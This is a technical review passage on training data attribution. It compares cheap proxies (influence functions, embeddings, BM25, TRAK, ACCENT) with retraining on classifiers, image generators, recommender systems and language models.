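Both rankings are themselves proxies that take little compute. The first uses a simpler model to estimate the effect of relabelling, and the second is an embedding similarity that uses the network's pattern of active neurons as the embedding. The experiment compares these proxies with random choice and with another embedding similarity, the Euclidean distance between the training item and the query.

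All the methods chose from the same filtered list of training items. Kim and colleagues suggest, for example, keeping only items that resemble the query in protected group (such as sex or race) and in predicted outcome. On the three small datasets, each method relabelled one item at a time and could try about a tenth of the candidates. On the four larger datasets, each method could relabel groups of up to 0.1 percent of the training set (4 to 28 items, depending on the dataset), with ten attempts at each group size.

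For the small datasets, Kim and colleagues also tried every candidate label in turn, which gives the true number of queries that a single changed label can flip.

| Dataset | Queries | Exhaustive search | Combined ranking | Random choice | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Student | 121 | 24 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| German credit | 182 | 38 | 38 | 17 | 15 |
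| Compas (reoffending) | 200 | – | 27 | 10 | 5 |
| Credit card default | 200 | – | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Bank marketing | 200 | – | 24 | 9 | 11 |
| Adult (income) | 200 | – | 44 | 15 | 15 |

On the small datasets, the combined ranking found 61 of the 65 existing explanations, compared with 31 for random choice and 28 for distance. On the larger datasets, it found explanations for 113 of 800 queries, compared with 39 each for random choice and distance. The combined ranking also needed fewer attempts. Its first choice flipped the prediction for 32 of the 65 queries, compared with 6 each for random choice and distance.

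Distance thus did no better than chance, but it is a weak example of embedding similarity because Kim and colleagues measured it on the preprocessed input features, such as scaled ages and encoded job categories, rather than on anything the network had learned. Neuron similarity alone found 50 of the 65 explanations. Like distance, it doesn't use labels, so the choice of embedding accounts for the difference between distance's 28 and its 50. The linear regression alone found 59.

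An item that flips a prediction when relabelled may be only one of several that could. On the student and German credit data, trying about a tenth of the candidates at random produced a flip for 30 of the 62 queries that had an explanation. If only one label could flip each prediction, random choice would have succeeded about a tenth of the time. The higher rate suggests that several labels, perhaps around six, could each flip a typical prediction, so a refused applicant who learns of one such record should not conclude that it alone was responsible.

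Kim and colleagues fixed the random seeds, so retraining on unchanged data would give the same model. Any flip must therefore come from the changed labels. But even a tiny change in the labels can grow during training and produce a rather different network. Kim and colleagues also stopped training when validation loss stopped improving, so a changed label could change how long training ran. Some flips may therefore occur with only one seed, and the counts do not separate these from flips that would occur with most seeds.

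Such accidents probably don't explain the advantage of the combined ranking, because random selection had just as many chances to produce them. With random selection, the larger datasets allowed 40 to 280 retrainings per query, but only about 5 percent of the predictions flipped.

The results are weak evidence about deletion, because relabelling and deletion can rank items differently. In the three-point regression example, relabelling item C had the largest effect, but deleting it changed the prediction less than deleting B did. The results also do not show how well any proxy predicts the size of an effect, because Kim and colleagues report no correlations with retraining. They left out influence functions because the implementations they tried were too slow. Slowness is a good reason not to use those implementations on such small networks, but it does not show that their scores are inaccurate.

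### Predicted and actual flips in logistic regression

Influence functions are much faster to compute for logistic regression. Two earlier studies used them to predict which groups of training items would flip a prediction if removed, then retrained without those items to check. Logistic regression with a penalty has a single minimum, so the retraining results don't vary with the random seed.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for sets of training items whose deletion would flip a prediction. Their first method estimates how much deleting each item would change the query's predicted probability, then adds up the largest changes in the required direction until the total would carry the probability across the threshold. A second method looks for a smaller set within the first. It uses a Newton step to approximate the model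 without the first set, recomputes the estimates, and repeats until it finds no smaller set. For essays represented by word counts, the second method reduced the average set from 352 items to 134.

In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) adapted the first version to relabelling. Both studies represented texts by word counts or by embeddings from BERT, a pretrained language model. The table gives percentages of the test texts, and its deletion results use the second version.

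| Texts and representation | Deletion: set found | Deletion: prediction flipped | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: prediction flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, word counts | 78 | 78 | 100 | 72 |
| Movie reviews, BERT | 79 | 72 | 100 | 73 |
| Essays, word counts | 12 | 11 | 77 | 40 |
| Essays, BERT | 9 | 8 | 76 | 39 |
| Hate speech, word counts | 67 | 60 | 99 | 87 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 53 | 44 | 99 | 86 |
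| Tweets, word counts | 99 | 91 | 100 | 75 |
| Tweets, BERT | 90 | 68 | 100 | 68 |

When the deletion method found a set of training items, removing it flipped the prediction in 76 to 100 percent of cases. For relabelling, the share was 51 to 87 percent. Yang, Xu and Yu's retraining results therefore do not support their conclusion that relabelling fewer than 2 percent of the training items can always flip a prediction. One probable reason for the lower share is that the relabelling method makes a single pass and never updates its scores as the model changes.

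Flipping a prediction takes fewer training items when they are relabelled than when they are deleted. On data without added errors, the relabelling method proposed an average of 67 items for loans, 139 for movie reviews and 49 for hate speech, compared with 440, 637 and 412 for the better deletion method. These averages include sets that would not have flipped the prediction after retraining. The direction of the difference still makes sense, because relabelling an item removes support for its original class and adds support for the other, while deletion only removes support.

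An explanation can be as short as one training item. In one example, a classifier judged a favourable movie review to be negative, and deleting a single negative review from the training data would have reversed the prediction. The two reviews have little in common beyond mentioning sex and drugs. Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest that such a superficial resemblance may be a reason to overrule the prediction.

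Yang, Xu and Yu also tested whether the sets reveal prejudiced labels. They gave 40 percent of the borrowers in a loan dataset an arbitrary tag X and the rest a tag Y, then marked 90 percent of the creditworthy borrowers with tag X as defaulters. On average, the altered records made up 60 percent of the proposed set for misclassified applicants with tag X and 23 percent for those with tag Y. If half of the borrowers had originally defaulted, about 26 percent of all records marked as defaults were altered, so choosing at random among those records would give about the figure for tag Y and far less than the figure for tag X.

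Neither study tested embedding similarity, but the relabelling study compared its own score with gradient similarity on 100 movie reviews. Relabelling the items that its score ranked highest changed the predicted probability more than relabelling those with the highest gradient dot product or cosine, partly because the competing scores don't estimate the effect of relabelling.

### Deleting images until a classifier fails

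For neural networks, the best rankings in flip tests come from retraining itself. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each query, they then fitted a linear function, called a *datamodel*, that predicts the hard margin from the list of images in the training half. The hard margin is negative when the classifier is wrong, and an image's coefficient measures how much its presence raises the margin. This method takes far too much computation to serve as a practical proxy for retraining, but it gives a standard for judging proxies that take less.

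For each of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 10, 20, 40 or more training images with the largest coefficients and retrained several times for each number removed. They used the results to estimate how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, then added 20 percent to be safe. They repeated the search with influence functions, TracIn and distance in a pretrained embedding space.

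Removing images selected with datamodels could flip 20 percent of the predictions with fewer than 40 images removed for each, under 0.1 percent of the training set. With the best of the other rankings, this took more than 600 images. When the researchers removed the final set and retrained, the average prediction was wrong for over 90 percent of queries if the set was selected with datamodels, and for 60 percent if it was selected with the other rankings. With datamodels, about half of the predictions flipped after removing at most 250 images, or after relabelling only 35.

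Datamodels also predicted the sizes of these effects. Across removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images, the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured changes in margin was 0.96. Pooling all queries and group sizes raises this correlation, since larger groups tend to have larger effects. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a datamodel could rank groups of the same size for one query as accurately.

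Methods that need less computation have narrowed the gap. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Source*, a compromise between influence functions and unrolled differentiation. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments) instead of every training step.

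"Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation" tested Source by deletion on pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, rotated digits and pairs of sentences. For each dataset, it used 100 queries that the model classified correctly with all five random seeds, which excludes predictions that seed noise alone often changes. It removed the highest-ranked training items for each query, retrained with three seeds and checked whether the model now misclassified the query on average. Removing the items Source selected flipped more predictions than removing those selected by embedding similarity, TracIn, TRAK or influence functions. Source's advantage was larger for the rotated digits, where the network trained first on one set of images and then on another.

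On CIFAR-10, Source was the best method at flipping predictions, even though it did not have the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS). The two tests can rank methods differently because a flip depends only on the few hundred items at the top of the ranking.

### Image embeddings that compete with gradients

Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) give the main evidence for embedding similarity in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*. Their ranking uses a single image encoder trained with MoCo, a method that learns without labels by giving altered versions of the same picture similar embeddings. The ranking does not use the classifier whose predictions it is meant to explain.

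They also ranked only training images with the same label as the query, a filter they describe as critical. For a picture of an aeroplane, they considered only aeroplanes. They replaced the usual distance with a small linear classifier that separates the query's embedding from all the other embeddings in its class, and ranked highest the images that fall closest to the query's side. This emphasises the features that make the query unusual within its class, such as a rare viewing angle. The inverse Hessian has a similar role in the influence function.

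For each of 100 CIFAR-10 queries, the test measured the smallest number of removals, up to 1,280, that made an average training run misclassify the query. With fewer than 500 removals, the MoCo ranking flipped 23 percent of the predictions. Datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks did equally well, and TRAK, averaged over 20 networks, flipped 16 percent. With up to 1,280 removals, MoCo flipped 55 percent, the datamodels 31 percent and TRAK 28 percent. Datamodels fitted to all 300,000 networks were better than all three at choosing which items to remove.

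For relabelling, the MoCo embedding nearly matched even the datamodels from 300,000 networks. Changing fewer than 30 labels to the classifier's second choice flipped 47 percent of the predictions with MoCo and 50 percent with the datamodels. TRAK flipped only 20 percent, even with 100 networks.

Singla and colleagues also tested 30 queries on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Removing fewer than 16 training images selected with an embedding flipped 4 of the 30 predictions, and removing fewer than 130 flipped 16. TRAK with up to four networks needed considerably more removals. It usually needs more than four networks to work well, but four already took 160 gigabytes of storage. Thirty queries is a small sample, but the result shows that an embedding can sometimes find a small set of training images whose removal flips a prediction after retraining.

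### Removing similar images from generators

Similar experiments on image generators have been less favourable to embeddings. A diffusion model gradually turns random noise into a picture. It has no predicted class to flip, so researchers remove training images, retrain the model, start again from the same noise and measure how much the picture changes.

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, ran a removal test on three datasets, with six seeds. For every generated picture, they took the top 2 percent of each ranking, then removed all of these images together and retrained from scratch. As a control, they removed the same number of random images. The table gives the probability that a picture regenerated after the targeted removal differs more from its original than one regenerated after the random removal, so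 0.5 is chance level. The figures are averages over four measures of image similarity.

| Ranking | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP embedding | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO embedding | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
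| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

CLIP is an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and DINO is trained on pictures alone. D-TRAK, DAS and TID compare gradients, correcting for curvature. MUCS trains the model to forget the generated picture, then checks which training images the model reproduces less well.

CLIP and DINO did better than random removal on all three datasets, but clearly worse than the other methods on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10. On MS-COCO the gap was small, and DINO was within the margin of error of DAS and MUCS. The ranking also depends on how change is measured. When Liu, Serrà and colleagues judged the MS-COCO pictures only by their CLIP embeddings, which mostly reflect a picture's subject, removing the items selected with DINO had the largest effect.

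*TIDE*, the last method in the table, compares embeddings. A small network turns the diffusion model's internal activations into a list of 768 numbers, and it is trained so that the cosine similarities between these lists reproduce TID's ranking. TIDE did slightly better than TID on CIFAR-10 and somewhat worse on the other two datasets, and it scores the training set for a new picture in milliseconds. Comparing embeddings can therefore work well in this test if the embedding is trained to reflect which training images affect the model.

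TID leaves out the residual and the leverage correction, although its derivation includes both. Restoring them changed its CIFAR-10 result only from 0.835 to 0.838. Both factors can reorder the items in linear regression, but this test may not detect errors in the scores of individual images because it removes many images at once and counts a change in any direction.

Other removal tests gave broadly similar results. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) regenerated 60 pictures for each of two datasets. Removing the images closest in CLIP space gave a median pixel distance from the original of 6.68 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and 10.30 on a set of faces. Removing the images chosen by D-TRAK, which uses gradients, gave 7.68 and 13.18. The paper's own method, which uses only the data, gave 8.43 and 14.38, so a measure of this kind can beat a gradient method.

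In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024), removing the training images selected by an unlearning method had more effect than removing those selected by image features or gradient methods, however many images were removed. Comparing raw pixels or captions worked poorly, as did two of the gradient methods.

*TRAK* (2023) reports a related test that retrained CLIP itself. Removing the nearest neighbours in CLIP space weakened the learned link between a picture and its caption by 0.11, much less than removing the items TRAK chose. Removing TracIn's choices had no significant effect. In this test, CLIP's own embedding was a poor guide to which training items mattered, though better than TracIn, which is a gradient method.

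### What could reconcile the image results

Differences between the encoders probably explain part of the disagreement. In Singla and colleagues' experiments, MoCo embeddings flipped more predictions than embeddings from the same kind of network trained with labels, even though both rankings used the same-class filter. Most other encoders trained without labels also beat the labelled one, but an early version of DINO did not. Liu, Serrà and colleagues tested CLIP and a later DINO but not MoCo, so these results don't show whether MoCo would also have done well on generators.

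The label filter matters for classifiers because embeddings ignore labels, and removing a similar picture with a different label may strengthen the correct prediction. The filter largely fixes this, but it cannot make up for a poor embedding. Kim and colleagues also used a filtered list when they tested Euclidean distance, which still did no better than chance. For generators, any change in the generated picture counts, so the lack of a filter is a less convincing explanation for the weak results of CLIP and DINO.

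Embedding distance is also better suited to relabelling tests than to deletion tests. In linear regression, the effect of deleting an item depends on its residual, but the effect of relabelling it does not. Embeddings contain no residuals, and this omission matters less when the test changes labels. This fits the finding that MoCo nearly matched the best datamodels at relabelling but not at deletion, though a neural network need not follow the linear formula.

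The number of removed images may matter most. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so removing 1,280 takes away about a quarter of the query's class. Near-copies sit close together in an embedding, so selecting by embedding distance removes them together. A method that estimates individual effects may give each copy a low score because the others can replace it. This could be why MoCo only matched the smaller datamodels below 500 removals but was far ahead of them at 1,280.

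An explanation has to be short for a person to check it. With datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks, removing fewer than 40 training images per prediction was enough to flip a fifth of the CIFAR-10 predictions. When images were chosen by MoCo embedding similarity, flipping a similar share took nearly 500 removals per prediction. The gap is more than tenfold, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different queries and search procedures. These results suggest that deleting the few most similar CIFAR-10 images and retraining will usually not change the prediction.

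## Recommender systems: explanations from a user's own history

Recommender systems learn from interactions, such as one user's rating of one film. An explanation can draw on the user's own interactions alone, and a short explanation is easier to find when so few training items could matter. To test the explanation "We recommended this film because you watched these two", one can remove those two interactions from the training data and retrain the recommender. If the explanation is correct, a different film will rank first for that user.

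Some users' histories are short enough to test exhaustively. Hasami (2025), in *LLM-augmented counterfactual explanations*, reports a median of 4 interactions per user in a collection of Amazon video-game reviews and 76 in MovieLens 1M, which contains a million film ratings. Four interactions form only 15 non-empty sets, so one could retrain without each set in turn. With 76 interactions, there are 2,850 pairs alone, so a proxy helps by suggesting which sets to try.

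### Estimating the effect of one rating

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions*, found a fast way to compute influence functions for recommenders. They started with matrix factorisation, which gives each user $u$ a vector $p_u$ and each film $i$ a vector $q_i$, and predicts the rating $p_u^\top q_i$. With 16 numbers per vector, MovieLens 1M needs about 156,000 parameters, but only 32 of them enter the prediction for one user and one film. Ratings that involve neither that user nor that film have a zero gradient for those 32 parameters. *Fast Influence Analysis* (FIA) therefore uses only these parameters and the $n'$ ratings that involve the user or the film:

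$$\Delta_z\approx\frac{1}{n'}\;\nabla\hat y_{ui}^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

Here $z$ is the deleted rating, $\hat y_{ui}$ is the predicted rating, and the gradients and the Hessian cover only the 32 parameters. On MovieLens 1M, this took 1.2 seconds per prediction instead of nearly five minutes.

FIA leaves out indirect effects. Deleting a rating changes the rated film's vector, which changes the vectors of other users who rated that film, which then change the recommended film's vector. *Neural collaborative filtering* (NCF) adds another source of error because it passes the user's and the film's vectors through a neural network shared by all users, and FIA ignores changes in that network. Cheng and colleagues justify this by noting that a single rating has much less weight in the network, which is shaped by up to a million ratings, than in the two vectors, which are shaped by only a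 few hundred. But a rating with little weight can still have a large effect on the network, since the inverse Hessian can amplify it in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

FIA was tested on 100 predictions. For each one, the rating with the largest estimated influence was deleted, the model was retrained several times, and the results were averaged. The Pearson correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98 to 0.99 for matrix factorisation and 0.92 to 0.93 for NCF. Only the largest influences were tested, because variation between random seeds would easily hide smaller ones. The test deleted only one rating per prediction, so it doesn't show whether FIA correctly ranks the ratings within a single user's history.

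Even a user's most influential rating can have a tiny effect on a prediction. For one user with 53 ratings, matrix factorisation predicted 4.04 stars for *The Lion King*. Deleting the most influential of those ratings would change the prediction by an estimated 0.036 stars. An explanation therefore has to combine several interactions, unless two films have almost equal scores.

### How ACCENT builds an explanation

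Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, introduced *ACCENT*, which uses FIA to choose such a combination. It compares the top film $r$ with a rival $s$ from the same user's recommendations. For each interaction $z$, it estimates how far deletion would lower each film's score. If $d_z(r)$ and $d_z(s)$ are the estimated falls, deleting $z$ narrows the gap between the two films by $d_z(r)-d_z(s)$. ACCENT starts with the interaction that narrows the gap most and keeps adding interactions to a set $S$ until

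$$\sum_{z\in S}\big[d_z(r)-d_z(s)\big]>\hat y_r-\hat y_s.$$

If no remaining interaction would narrow the gap, the method stops searching for that rival. It repeats the search for each rival in the user's original top 5, 10 or 20, then returns the smallest set found and the film that should take first place.

Suppose the top film scores 0.90 and a rival scores 0.80, so the gap is 0.10.

| Film in the user's history | Estimated fall, top film | Estimated fall, rival | Gap narrows by |
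|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

ACCENT picks B and C, which together should narrow the gap by 0.11. Film A has the largest effect on the top film, but it supports the rival almost as much. A method that used only the top film's score would start with A and need all three.

If each actual effect is 80 percent of its estimate, the estimates and effects correlate perfectly, but deleting B and C narrows the gap by only 0.088, so the top film stays first.

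### Why explanations fail after retraining

Tran and colleagues tested ACCENT on two recommenders, NCF and *relational collaborative filtering* (RCF), using 61,054 film ratings from 452 users. They retrained each recommender without each user's proposed set and checked whether the predicted rival took first place. RCF also uses data on how films are related, and gives each film in the user's history an attention weight that determines how much it contributes to a score. The table shows the results for rivals from the top five.

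| Recommender | How the method ranks interactions | Explanations that held | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | FIA, effect on the top film | 56.0% | 7.98 |
| NCF | ACCENT, effect on the gap | 57.3% | 4.73 |
| RCF | Attention weights | 77.0% | 3.55 |
| RCF | FIA, effect on the top film | 81.6% | 4.15 |
| RCF | ACCENT, effect on the gap | 81.9% | 2.83 |

ACCENT found much smaller sets of a user's past actions than FIA alone, but its explanations were hardly more likely to hold when the model was retrained without those actions. Both methods use the same influence estimates, and a better search can't correct errors in the estimates.

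For NCF, the estimated and actual score drops had a correlation of 0.77, yet about 43 percent of the explanations failed, mainly because the estimates were the wrong size. The root mean square error of the sets' estimated influences was 0.36, while the actual influences had a standard deviation of 0.34, so guessing the average influence for every set would have given slightly smaller errors than ACCENT's estimates. For RCF, the root mean square error was 1.17 and the standard deviation was about 3.7, so the estimates were far more informative.

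Rescaling the NCF estimates might make them more accurate. If 0.77 is a Pearson correlation over the same sets, the best straight-line correction would reduce the typical error from 0.36 to about 0.22. Fitting that line would require retraining for a sample of users, but the correction could then apply to all users.

Tran and colleagues attribute the errors partly to FIA's assumption that a deletion changes only the user's and the film's vectors. They also found that ACCENT sometimes overestimates the influence of a set, and therefore stops too early, because it sums the effects of single deletions, which aren't additive. The missing leverage correction can't explain the overestimation, since in linear regression omitting it makes the estimates too small. Choosing the interactions with the highest estimates probably contributes, because those estimates tend to be too high.

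ACCENT is sensitive to these errors because it stops as soon as the estimated gap closes. If its estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low, a set that only just closes the estimated gap would close the actual gap about half the time.

Tran and colleagues suggest retraining without the chosen set of interactions after ACCENT stops, and adding more interactions to the set if the top film still ranks first. This would fix sets that are too small but not shorten sets that are too large, because a set can pass the check even when only some of its interactions were necessary.

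An explanation counts as a success only if the predicted rival takes first place. The check is strict in this respect, because an explanation fails if a third film takes first place, even though the recommendation changed. But the researchers did not run a control that deleted the same number of interactions at random, so some successes may have had little to do with which interactions were deleted.

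*Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders that predict a user's next action from earlier ones, using data on music, places, Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts. Changing one random interaction of one user and retraining drastically altered the recommendation lists of all users, even though the researchers had removed all other randomness from training. Accuracy hardly changed. For one model, the average reciprocal rank of the correct next item fell from 0.8250 to 0.8241. Some of the changes to the lists may occur with only one seed, as in the fairness experiments of Kim and colleagues.

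### How validity varies with the recommender

*On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the retraining check with 100 users per dataset. For NCF on nearly the same film data, retraining confirmed 54 percent of ACCENT's explanations, close to the original 57 percent. On restaurant ratings from Yelp, it confirmed only 27 to 29 percent, depending on how many competing items ACCENT considered.

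Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tried a proxy that continues training without an interaction, using a *factorisation machine*, another kind of recommender. At most 10 percent of these explanations held when the model was retrained. The method may have mistaken the effect of extra training for the effect of the deletion, as in the non-convergence gap. The researchers blame the warm start, since further training doesn't make the model forget the interaction. That seems less likely, because it alone would make the estimated effects too small, and the search would then collect more interactions than necessary. In fact, the method tended to propose very small sets, and those that worked contained only 1 to 1.3 interactions on average.

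In another experiment, they varied the length of the vectors in NCF from 8 to 32 numbers. Longer vectors let the model fit the film ratings better, but ACCENT's explanations tended to get worse. They suggest that a poorly fitted model has little confidence in its top recommendation, so a small change can replace it. Explaining a well-fitted model requires more accurate influence estimates.

This fits the earlier finding that predictions near a threshold flip easily, but the evidence is limited. Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured the model's error on its training data, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations. Longer vectors also give each user more parameters to fit with the same few ratings, which raises leverage and makes influence estimates less accurate. The comparison between datasets shows the opposite pattern, since NCF fitted the Yelp data less well and ACCENT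 also did worse there.

### Scoring explanations by retraining

A yes-or-no check treats a narrow success and a clear one alike. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, replace it with a score called *counterfactual proximity*. They retrain without the explanation's interactions and compare the originally recommended film $r$ with the best of the other films:

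$$\max_{j\neq r}\hat y'_j-\hat y'_r,$$

where $\hat y'$ is a score from the retrained model. If the best other film scores 0.75 and the original film 0.70, the result is 0.05, and the explanation holds. If the best other film scores only 0.62, the result is −0.08, and the original film remains first.

After retraining, any film may rank first, including one that the explanation removed, because the system now treats it as unseen. The explanation might then be "if you had not watched this film, we would have recommended it to you", which is true but not very helpful. The score also doesn't account for how far ahead the original film was before the deletion. If its lead was small, even a poor explanation can get a high score, so scores are comparable only between explanations of the same recommendation.

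To save time, Yao and colleagues also used a version that keeps the film vectors fixed and refits only the user vectors. They compared both versions with people's judgements, but did not compare the two versions' retraining results with each other. In a survey, 384 participants rated 12 explanations, each listing three films. Average ratings of whether an explanation helped participants understand the recommendation had a correlation of 0.44 with the full score, 0.42 with the faster version and 0.31 with embedding similarity. With only 12 explanations, these differences could easily be due to chance. People may also find an explanation helpful even when retraining would show that it is wrong.

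### Recent tests that keep the model fixed

Several recent studies avoid retraining. Many newer recommenders take a user's history as an input, so researchers can delete a film from it and see the new recommendations at once. This doesn't show what a retrained model would recommend, because the training data is unchanged.

*From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven explanation methods in this way. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens 1M, ACCENT deleted about one interaction per case and pushed a recommended film out of the top five in 15 percent of cases. LXR, which learns to mark the important interactions, succeeded in 76 percent of cases but deleted about 11 interactions on average. These figures are not comparable with the 57 percent for NCF, partly because a film that loses first place may still be in the top five.

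Many such tests delete a growing share of the history and track how soon the film drops out of the list. In *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025) object that this averages over the whole history instead of rewarding short explanations. Deleting a fixed percentage also treats users unequally, since 10 percent is one interaction for one user and 30 interactions for another.

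Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, found that ACCENT proposed no set of history items in 15 percent of cases on MovieLens 1M and 27 percent on the Amazon data. When they filtered out films that did not fit a user's usual taste, to make the explanations seem more natural, the MovieLens figure rose to 21 percent. In his later thesis, Hasami calls retraining a faithful test but says it takes too much computation to repeat for every explanation. He instead trains a small classifier to predict from a user's history whether the recommender would suggest a given film, then removes the explanation from that history. The classifier's predictions can also differ from the results of retraining.

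*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to turn sets found by an existing method into written explanations. Better wording may make an explanation easier to follow, but whether it is true still depends on the set.

The attention results of Tran and colleagues give some idea of how often an explanation found with a fixed model still holds after retraining. They chose each set of films by deleting films from the user's history until the recommendation changed, with all of RCF's parameters fixed. After retraining, 77 percent of these explanations still held.

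## Language models: text overlap, embeddings and gradients compared

One can explain a film recommendation by searching the few dozen interactions in a user's history, but a language model's answer could depend on any of millions of documents, too many to retrain without each in turn. Li, Le and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, and the 2.2 million examples its developers used for one stage of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset). Computing a gradient for every example took about 68 hours on one graphics processor. If each retraining run took only that long, deleting every example in turn would take about 17,000 years on that processor, even without repeat runs to average out seed noise.

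Researchers use four substitutes for retraining without each document. They compare the rankings that two proxies produce. They plant invented facts in the training data and check whether a proxy retrieves the documents that state them. They train a second model on a corpus without a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They also run a *tail-patch test*, which trains the finished model for one more step on the retrieved documents and measures whether the answer becomes more probable. None of these methods measures the effect of deleting a single document, and the proxy that performs best can differ between them.

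### How far word overlap and influence scores agree

The cheapest proxy doesn't use the model at all. *BM25*, a standard formula in search engines, scores a document by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more, each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and long documents get a discount. If a word $w$ occurs $c_q(w)$ times in the query and $c_d(w)$ times in the document, a common version of the score is

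$$\sum_w c_q(w)\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{n-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\Big)\,\frac{c_d(w)}{c_d(w)+k\,(1-b+b\,\ell_d/\bar\ell)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents, $n_w$ is the number containing the word, $\ell_d/\bar\ell$ is the document's length relative to the average, and $k$ and $b$ are constants. With 2,500 documents, the logarithm is 3.9 for a word that occurs in 50 of them and 0.0002 for a word that occurs in all of them, so a single rare name can determine the ranking.

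Anders and colleagues compared BM25 with EK-FAC influence scores on six language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model completed 100 short prompts, such as "To open the locked door, you'll need", and both proxies ranked 100,000 web documents for each completed prompt. On OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11 percent of their documents on average, compared with the 0.1 percent expected from unrelated rankings. Without the curvature correction in the influence scores, the overlap was only 1 percent. The overlap also varied by prompt, from almost complete to none.

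This experiment compares two proxies without retraining any models, so it can't show which proxy is closer to the deletion effect. Anders and colleagues also used the same random sample of web documents for all six models, regardless of what each model had trained on. If a document was never in a model's training data, its deletion effect is zero, but both proxies can still rank it highly.

The rise from 1 to 11 percent also doesn't show that BM25 is a good stand-in for retraining. If two proxies each have a Pearson correlation of $r$ with the true effects, their correlation with each other can be anything from $2r^2-1$ to 1. For $r=0.4$, roughly the level in the single-deletion test on GPT-2, the range is −0.68 to 1. Two proxies can also agree because they share an error, for instance if both give high scores to any document that contains the query's rare words.

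Of BM25's top 100 documents, 34 percent were among the top 1,000 by influence, while 28 percent of the top 100 by influence were among BM25's top 1,000. Anders and colleagues suggest saving time by using BM25 to pick candidates and then ranking those by influence. In a trial, they mixed each top-100 list with 100 random documents. Influence scores ranked one of BM25's top documents above a random one 83 percent of the time, but BM25 ranked one of the influence function's top documents above a random one only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The 63 percent figure matters more for this plan, because the filter must keep the documents that the influence function would rank highest, and BM25 would probably lose many of them.

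### Finding the documents that state an invented fact

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark called *CATT* around facts that no model could already know. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on these facts. In one task, each of 50 made-up functions returns its own fixed value for any input number. Another language model wrote between 1 and 50 documents about each function, in styles such as tutorials and test files. The queries use a phrase that appears in none of these documents. The other task uses rules for sorting objects, such as sending a suitcase with a red strap to the "Birch" queue.

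If $N$ documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that a proxy places in its top $N$. Guessing gives a recall of about 0.02, or 0.01 with the distractors described below. The first five numeric columns are for the functions without distractors.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50, with distractors | 50, sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
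| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

BM25 does well because each function's name appears in the query and in that function's own documents but in no others. Each sorting rule also has its own property words. BM25 would give the same ranking for a model that had never trained on these documents, so its perfect recall is not evidence about what training did. Embedding similarity did poorly in almost every case, though Yu and colleagues tried only one version, the cosine between the last hidden states at the final token of each text.

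TRAK's decline is partly due to gradient compression. Keeping about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000 raised its recall from 0.07 to 0.51 with 50 documents per fact.

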